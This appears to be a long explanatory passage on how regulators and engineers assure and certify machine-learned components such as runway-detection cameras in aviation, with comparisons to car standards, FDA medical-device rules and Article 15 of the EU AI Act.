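Operator 1's camera fails 0.79 times per 100 approaches, about ten times too often. Its developers would have to improve the network or the monitor, or persuade the engineers to give the network a larger share. They would then need about 3,750 failure-free approaches to demonstrate the required rate with 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule. The 1% in step 2 must come from tests on the network's real failures.

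The people who train a model may never see such a calculation. Lewis and colleagues observe that developers often lack the system's context and requirements, especially when a separate team or outside company builds the model. In aviation, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) argues that the safety assessment must influence the choice of metrics from the top down.

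Average error is a poor measure for this purpose. A network that places every runway corner two pixels from its true position has the same average error as one that is exact on 99% of images and 200 pixels out on the rest. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the helicopter division of the manufacturer Leonardo, Dalla Corte (2026) instead proposes the exceedance rate, which is the share of outputs whose error is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 20 pixels, the rate is 0% for the first network and 1% for the second. Dalla Corte leaves the conversion to a probability of failure per flight hour for future work.

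The threshold has to be based on how errors affect the aircraft, which can vary during an approach. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the same distribution of network errors to two simulated approaches. The resulting estimates of altitude and sideways position were fairly accurate on the straight approach but very noisy on the curved one. A filter that combined successive estimates removed the large errors, but the simulation drew the error for each image independently, and correlated errors would be harder to filter out.

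### Safety assessments of two runway systems

The landing study includes one of the most detailed public examples of a safety assessment for a neural network. Balduzzi and colleagues classified the system's failures for two uses. In the advisory use, a pilot flies a visual approach in daylight and can check the guidance by looking outside. In the autonomous use, which they include only as an example, no pilot checks the guidance.

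| Failure condition | Advisory | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of guidance, undetected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, undetected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of monitoring | Major | Catastrophic |
| False warnings from the monitor | Minor | Minor |

The networks and their test scores are the same in both columns, but under the FAA's limits the tolerable rate of undetected wrong guidance is 10,000 times lower for the autonomous use. The assurance level for the guidance and monitoring functions rises from C to A.

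The function that first finds the runway stays at level D in both uses, which is hard to justify. For the autonomous use, the assessment considers only a loss of this function and assumes there is another way to land. But the study's fault tree for undetected wrong guidance includes the system locking on to the wrong runway or to something that is not a runway. In the flight tests, the system began tracking something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The researchers report that their later monitor easily recognises this situation. Even so, a false detection can be as dangerous as a wrong estimate of the runway's geometry.

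The study also lists quantities that the system's requirements should set targets for, such as false detections per flight hour and the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a given time. It does not divide a numerical budget among the components. Its fault trees cover only the two failure conditions that occurred in the flight tests, and they show causes but not their probabilities.

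A more recent FAA report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), examines a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a separate network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The report traces incorrect steering, a catastrophic failure condition, to misleading data from these three camera-and-network units, and then to weaknesses in the networks.

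They accept that any such network will sometimes be wrong on a new, ordinary image. They classify such an error as a failure condition if it could contribute to a failure of the system, although engineers would not call the network faulty. A single unit cannot detect the error, so they also require the flight management system, which receives all three outputs, to announce a failure if the outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

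Paul and colleagues present this rule as a simple illustration, and it has gaps. The three networks may share a weakness and agree on a wrong answer. A brief agreement would also restart the count. The time allowed matters too, because an aircraft flying at 40 metres a second covers 40 metres in ten cycles of a tenth of a second, but 400 metres in ten cycles of one second.

The published scores for the network in this example are also of little use for judging safety. Its loss was 15.7 on images taken at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. The loss combines the squared errors in position and heading, so it does not show which error was large or how often the aircraft would have left the runway. Paul and colleagues list an open question: how to give a learned model a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor. Without that probability, engineers cannot fill in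 all the numbers in the fault tree.

### From the tested network to the fielded one

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, but an aircraft or car has limited memory, electrical power and time for each image. They may therefore change the network before installing it:

- Quantisation stores the weights, and often the intermediate results, with fewer bits.
- Pruning removes weights that seem to have little effect.
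- A compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular processor and may merge or reorder calculations.
- The new processor may round differently from the one used in training.

If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to 8-bit numbers, the possible values are about 0.008 apart, and each weight changes by at most 0.004. For a unit with 1,000 inputs of size 1, these changes mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by about 0.07. In the worst case, they all push the sum in the same direction and shift it by 3.9. Even a small shift can change the answer when two classes have nearly equal scores.

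Comparing overall accuracy before and after conversion can miss such changes. Suppose both versions are right on 9,500 of 10,000 test images, but the converted network gets 100 images wrong that the original got right, and corrects 100 of the original's errors. Accuracy stays at 95%, although the answers differ on at least 200 images. If the new errors are all on images of pedestrians at night, the converted network is more dangerous. Developers should compare the two versions image by image and examine the disagreements.

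Repeating the whole test on the converted network used in the field is better still. Suppose the original network has no failures on 3,750 approaches, and the converted network behaves identically on all of them. These results put the original's failure rate and the rate of disagreement between the two networks each below 0.08%. Adding the two limits would allow the converted network to fail on up to 0.16% of approaches, twice the requirement. If the developers instead count the converted network's own failures on the same approaches, they get a limit of 0.08% directly.

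Both runway studies favour this kind of check. Balduzzi and colleagues converted their networks with an open-source compiler, without quantisation or pruning, and describe evaluating the installed networks on the development data to rule out significant differences. They argue that this reduces the need to prove every conversion step correct, because statistical guarantees can then apply to the installed network. They do not report how often the original and installed networks disagreed. Paul and colleagues propose testing a network after training and pruning, and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute, with data the development team has never used.

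Replaying stored images does not test whether the system can process them fast enough in flight. In the landing study's flight tests, the experimental computer processed images too slowly, so the system briefly lost track of the runway on one approach. It also lost track of the runway on another flight, when the aircraft manoeuvred sharply and the processing rate was limited. With enough time, the same networks could have given correct answers on every stored image. Developers therefore also need to test the complete system at full speed, including the camera and the software that uses the network's output.

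The image processing that precedes the network must also be the same on the aircraft as in testing. In the system that Paul and colleagues describe, software crops each camera image, converts it to grey and divides it into 128 squares. It averages the 16 brightest pixels in each square and then adjusts the overall brightness. They warn that properties verified in testing may no longer hold if the aircraft processes images differently. A change in camera position can cause the same problem. Their training and test images all come from a simulated camera on the right wing, but the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and the left wing. The centre line appears in a different part of those cameras' images, so the published scores are not evidence that the network would work with them.

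## How regulators approve learned systems with the evidence available

Regulators have to decide on applications now, although no available measure can show that a learned component fails as rarely as the strictest targets require. Aviation regulators have responded by limiting what applicants may propose. If a component's failure would do little harm, tests can support the claim that it meets its less strict target, and a pilot can often catch its mistakes. But EASA (2026) warned Asian and Pacific regulators that people may trust a system's output too much or too little, so putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

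### The draft aviation standard

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on learned systems in aviation. The committee is writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves for learned components. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, describes the scope of the standard's first issue. The first issue covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use, up to assurance level C. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but leaves out information security and human factors.

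The landing camera would qualify only in some uses. Balduzzi and colleagues assigned level C to its landing guidance when a pilot can see the runway and level A when the aircraft lands without a pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

The draft treats a model and the processing of its data as one unit, called the machine learning constituent. Developers first define its requirements, prepare the data, and train and verify the model. They then install it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again as part of the system. Existing standards still apply to the ordinary code and electronics.

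The committee states in its presentation that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct or incorrect. It also states that safety in machine learning means meeting set performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. These two statements are hard to reconcile. A camera that fails on 0.05% of approaches can count as correct only if its requirements specify a tolerable failure rate.

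The standard is not yet available. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases have a target of 30 June 2027, so the first applicants may have to work without official examples.

### The European and American routes

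EASA is writing general requirements before it sets the rules for each kind of product. Early applicants work under its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition that requires them to meet each applicable objective in the agency's guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only offline supervised learning and allow no learned components at assurance level A or B. It also does not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

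EASA also sorts applications by the human's role, on a scale separate from the assurance levels. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. Its rules are at different stages:

- **NPA 2025-07**, published on 10 November 2025, proposes general specifications for Levels 1 and 2, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had yet to respond to the public comments.
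- **A second proposal** will apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. Aviacionaldia gave 2026 as the planned date.
- **The draft third issue of the concept paper**, which EASA published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, as well as reinforcement learning.

The FAA starts from individual applications. When a product raises a new problem, the agency and the applicant agree on a solution and record it in an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with frozen models and low-risk functions. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. Some American researchers want more general rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project,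 recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

Europe gives applicants a list of objectives in advance, but regulators can write objectives that are hard to meet in a useful way. For example, a vacuous bound satisfies LM-04. In the United States, regulators test requirements on a real product, but other companies learn little because they can't read the agreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues urge both agencies to publish more detailed issue papers for common uses, run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would all save money if one approval were valid in both Europe and the United States.

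### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The best-documented American case comes from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network to suggest the best altitude for a flight, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. A poor suggestion would mostly waste fuel or time, and the function is classified at level D.

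Collins began by giving the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings it used for training;
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function.

The two sides then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the method in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the FAA did not relax its requirements for the network. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the company had worked with the FAA for more than a year. The function offered no new capability because the aim was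 to test the certification path.

The low assurance level made the task much easier because, at level D, DO-178C does not require code coverage or tests of low-level requirements, both of which suit neural networks poorly. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) had already argued that a learned component could meet the level D objectives.

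The function is also easier to test than the landing camera, because the original algorithm can supply a reference answer for any input, while no algorithm can supply the true position of a runway in a new photograph. Developers can therefore generate as many test cases as their computing resources allow. Three million random cases without an unacceptable difference from the reference answer would put the rate of such differences below one in a million for that mix of inputs.

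The issue paper settles how Collins may show compliance, but equipment that contains the function still needs its own approval.

### Progress towards a first certified product

Daedalean, the FAA's partner in the landing study, has been seeking approval for a more demanding product, a traffic detector called PilotEye. It uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft, including gliders that do not broadcast their position. AIN (2025) reported in June that Daedalean wanted level C approval for PilotEye and a helicopter version, and that the FAA and EASA had completed two of their four audits.

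The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. A Daedalean roadmap shows an application in December 2021 and certification expected in 2023. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, later gave the expected date as early 2025. Daedalean's chief executive told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the aim was the end of that year. In October 2025, AOPA, the American pilots' association, described PilotEye as still undergoing certification. The aerospace company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean that December, for 180 million Swiss francs according to ASDNews (2025).

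Another product, a system that warns pilots of a runway overrun, may have been certified first. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the agency's first approvals might be for such systems, followed by traffic detection. In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation reported in *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* that one had been certified in Europe for Embraer's E2 jets. However, conventional software can also do this job, so the approval does not establish that a learned component has been certified. It remains unclear whether any learned avionics function has been certified.

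### Evidence about the process and the product

The draft standard relies mainly on a controlled development process. The FAA has objected and wants more attention to the finished model. It expects applicants to write requirements based on its six characteristics, such as expected error and sensitivity, and to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* states that assurance of learned systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance.

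The committee argues that a process with set objectives limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the objectives can be more rigorous where a failure would be more severe. Examining the process can also reveal whether test results are biased. Developers understate the error when they test many candidate networks and report only the best score. Regulators can't detect this selection from the finished network, but complete development records would show it.

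The argument for product evidence is that a good process does not guarantee a good model. The landing camera's developers could document every step perfectly and still produce a network that fails ten times too often. The networks D'Amour and colleagues trained by a single process differed in how well they handled new conditions, so an auditor who looked only at the process would have had no reason to prefer one to another. Ford takes a similar view, saying that Collins verifies a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the method behind it.

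At levels C and D, product evidence should take priority over process evidence, because testing can support the failure rates those levels require. Process evidence is still needed to show that the test was fair. At level A, neither is enough on its own, because testing cannot support the required failure rate and no process makes an image network free of faults.

The two positions overlap. The draft standard also requires a model to meet performance thresholds, and one of the FAA's six characteristics, data completeness, concerns the data behind the model. The two sides would disagree most about a model with excellent records and mediocre results, or the reverse.

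### Assurance cases for learned systems

An assurance case can combine both kinds of evidence in one written argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for this, AMLAS, in 2021. It divides the argument for a learned component into six stages: its role in the system, its safety requirements, its data, its training, its verification and its deployment. Developers state a claim at each stage and attach the evidence for it.

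UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers complete autonomous products such as driverless cars. It lists many hazards and topics that the safety case must address, but it does not prescribe a design or a failure rate. It requires independent assessment and monitoring after release. If the safety case assumes that a car misses one pedestrian in a million, for example, the manufacturer needs to track misses on the road and reconsider the case if the rate is higher.

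The FAA and NASA are considering a third approach, overarching properties, for software that existing standards do not suit. Paul and colleagues, who work for General Electric's successor companies, applied it to their hypothetical runway-alignment system in a report that the FAA funded but has not adopted as policy. The applicant has to show that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe the behaviour that people want.
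- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because nobody can trace its weights to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to list every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect. Each one must be addressed by a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems that operate in the real world.

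Paul and colleagues do not prescribe how to produce the evidence, so its quality depends on the applicant. Their example network has a large test set of 26,396 images, but the simulated images were taken one second apart and all show the same runway.

#### From a claim to its evidence

Suppose the landing camera's developers claim that network errors cause wrong guidance without a warning at most 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour. This was the network's share of the failure budget. They could support the claim as follows:

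| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network fails on at most 0.08% of approaches | No failures on 3,750 test approaches, run on the aircraft's computer |
| The monitor misses at most 1% of the network's failures | The monitor caught all 300 failures in a test |
| The test approaches represent actual use | Random sampling from the operator's flights |
| The aircraft makes one approach every two hours | The operator's flight schedule |

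The figures are consistent, because 0.0008 × 0.01 / 2 = 4 × 10⁻⁶. The zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence in each of the first two claims, and so at least 90% confidence that both are true.

The second row has a serious weakness, because the developers must have created the 300 failures artificially, perhaps by adding false runways to images. A network that fails on 0.08% of approaches would produce 300 failures only after about 375,000 approaches, and this one had none on 3,750. If the monitor misses 75% of real failures, as the detector of unfamiliar inputs did in the earlier example, wrong guidance could occur 3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, 75 times the claimed limit.

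The fourth row could also fail. A flying school whose aircraft make six approaches an hour would have 12 times as many failures per hour as predicted in the case, even if the camera performed as claimed on every approach.

#### Whether assurance cases hide weak evidence

Critics argue that assurance cases make such weaknesses easy to overlook. The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. The Nimrod review had found a safety case of this kind two years earlier. A neat structure can also make an engineer's opinion appear to carry as much weight as a large random test. If an argument depends on five claims and an assessor is 90% confident in each, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 50%.

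Defenders reply that an outsider can challenge a written argument more easily than the mostly unwritten one behind a standard. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to record and answer each "defeater", a reason a claim might be false. For the landing camera, "the 300 failures were artificial" would be a defeater of the second claim.

The reply is convincing only if an independent reviewer has the time, skill and authority to reject the case. Such a reviewer could find the landing camera's problem by asking where the 300 failures came from, which a checklist entry such as "monitor tested" might never prompt anyone to ask.

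### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

General rules in other industries cover many of the same properties but rarely specify how good a learned component has to be. The table compares two international standards for cars, the American system for medical devices, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems.

| Rule | Properties named | Numerical threshold | Status |
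|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Safety of the intended function | The manufacturer sets its own | Published in 2022, voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Several, including robustness and generalisation | None | Published in December 2024, voluntary |
| FDA clearance | Safety and effectiveness, compared with an existing device | None in general; some products have their own | In force; change plans in law since December 2022 |
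| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | None | Original dates August 2026 and August 2027; the Commission proposed a delay |

#### Cars

ISO 21448 deals with cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, such as one whose camera cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous, then try to reduce the risk from known hazards and discover unknown ones. The manufacturer chooses the acceptable level of risk and works out how much testing would show that the car meets it.

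ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for learned components. Developers derive requirements for the model and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements, then support them with an assurance argument. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a type of document ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, suggest an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. Demonstrating this by the zero-failure rule would take 30 million hours without a death, or about eight years for 1,000 vehicles operating ten hours a day. The limit applies to the whole driving system, so the manufacturer still has to work out how often its pedestrian detector may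 fail.

#### Medical devices

Most medical devices that need American clearance before sale must be "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. By January 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices through its various routes, so medical regulators have far more experience than aviation regulators of approving learned components. An error usually affects one patient at a time, and developers can often compare a device with expert diagnoses in a trial of manageable size.

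Individual trials do set thresholds. IDx-DR looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs without needing a doctor to interpret them. In its main trial, published in 2018, it had to find more than 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity). Among 819 patients, it achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The sensitivity estimate passed the threshold, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%. The FDA authorised the device through a route for new kinds of product.

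The FDA also lets manufacturers get planned updates authorised in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, explains how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

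The value of a plan depends on its tests. Suppose a manufacturer is allowed to release a retrained tumour detector if its sensitivity has fallen by no more than two percentage points. With 200 tumours in the test and a sensitivity of about 90%, the result can vary by about four points in either direction by chance. If each version is compared only with its predecessor, five updates could also lower sensitivity by a total of ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the originally authorised one would prevent this gradual decline.

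#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may use backup systems to achieve it. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so a provider could split the tests that researchers group together as robustness between two sections of its evidence.

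As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these requirements to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The date that applies to a manufacturer therefore depends on the amended Act.

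For aircraft and cars, the Act requires the Commission to take Article 15's requirements into account when making rules under the laws for those industries, rather than applying the article directly. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this part of the Act. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is concerned that the delayed ED-324 standard may not be ready in time to support these rules.

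For products that Article 15 covers, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing detailed standards, including one on accuracy and robustness, but they missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. If a provider follows a standard cited in the EU's *Official Journal*, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Even a finished standard can only specify how to measure accuracy and robustness across many kinds of system, so the acceptable failure rate for a particular product will still have to come from an analysis of the harm it could do.
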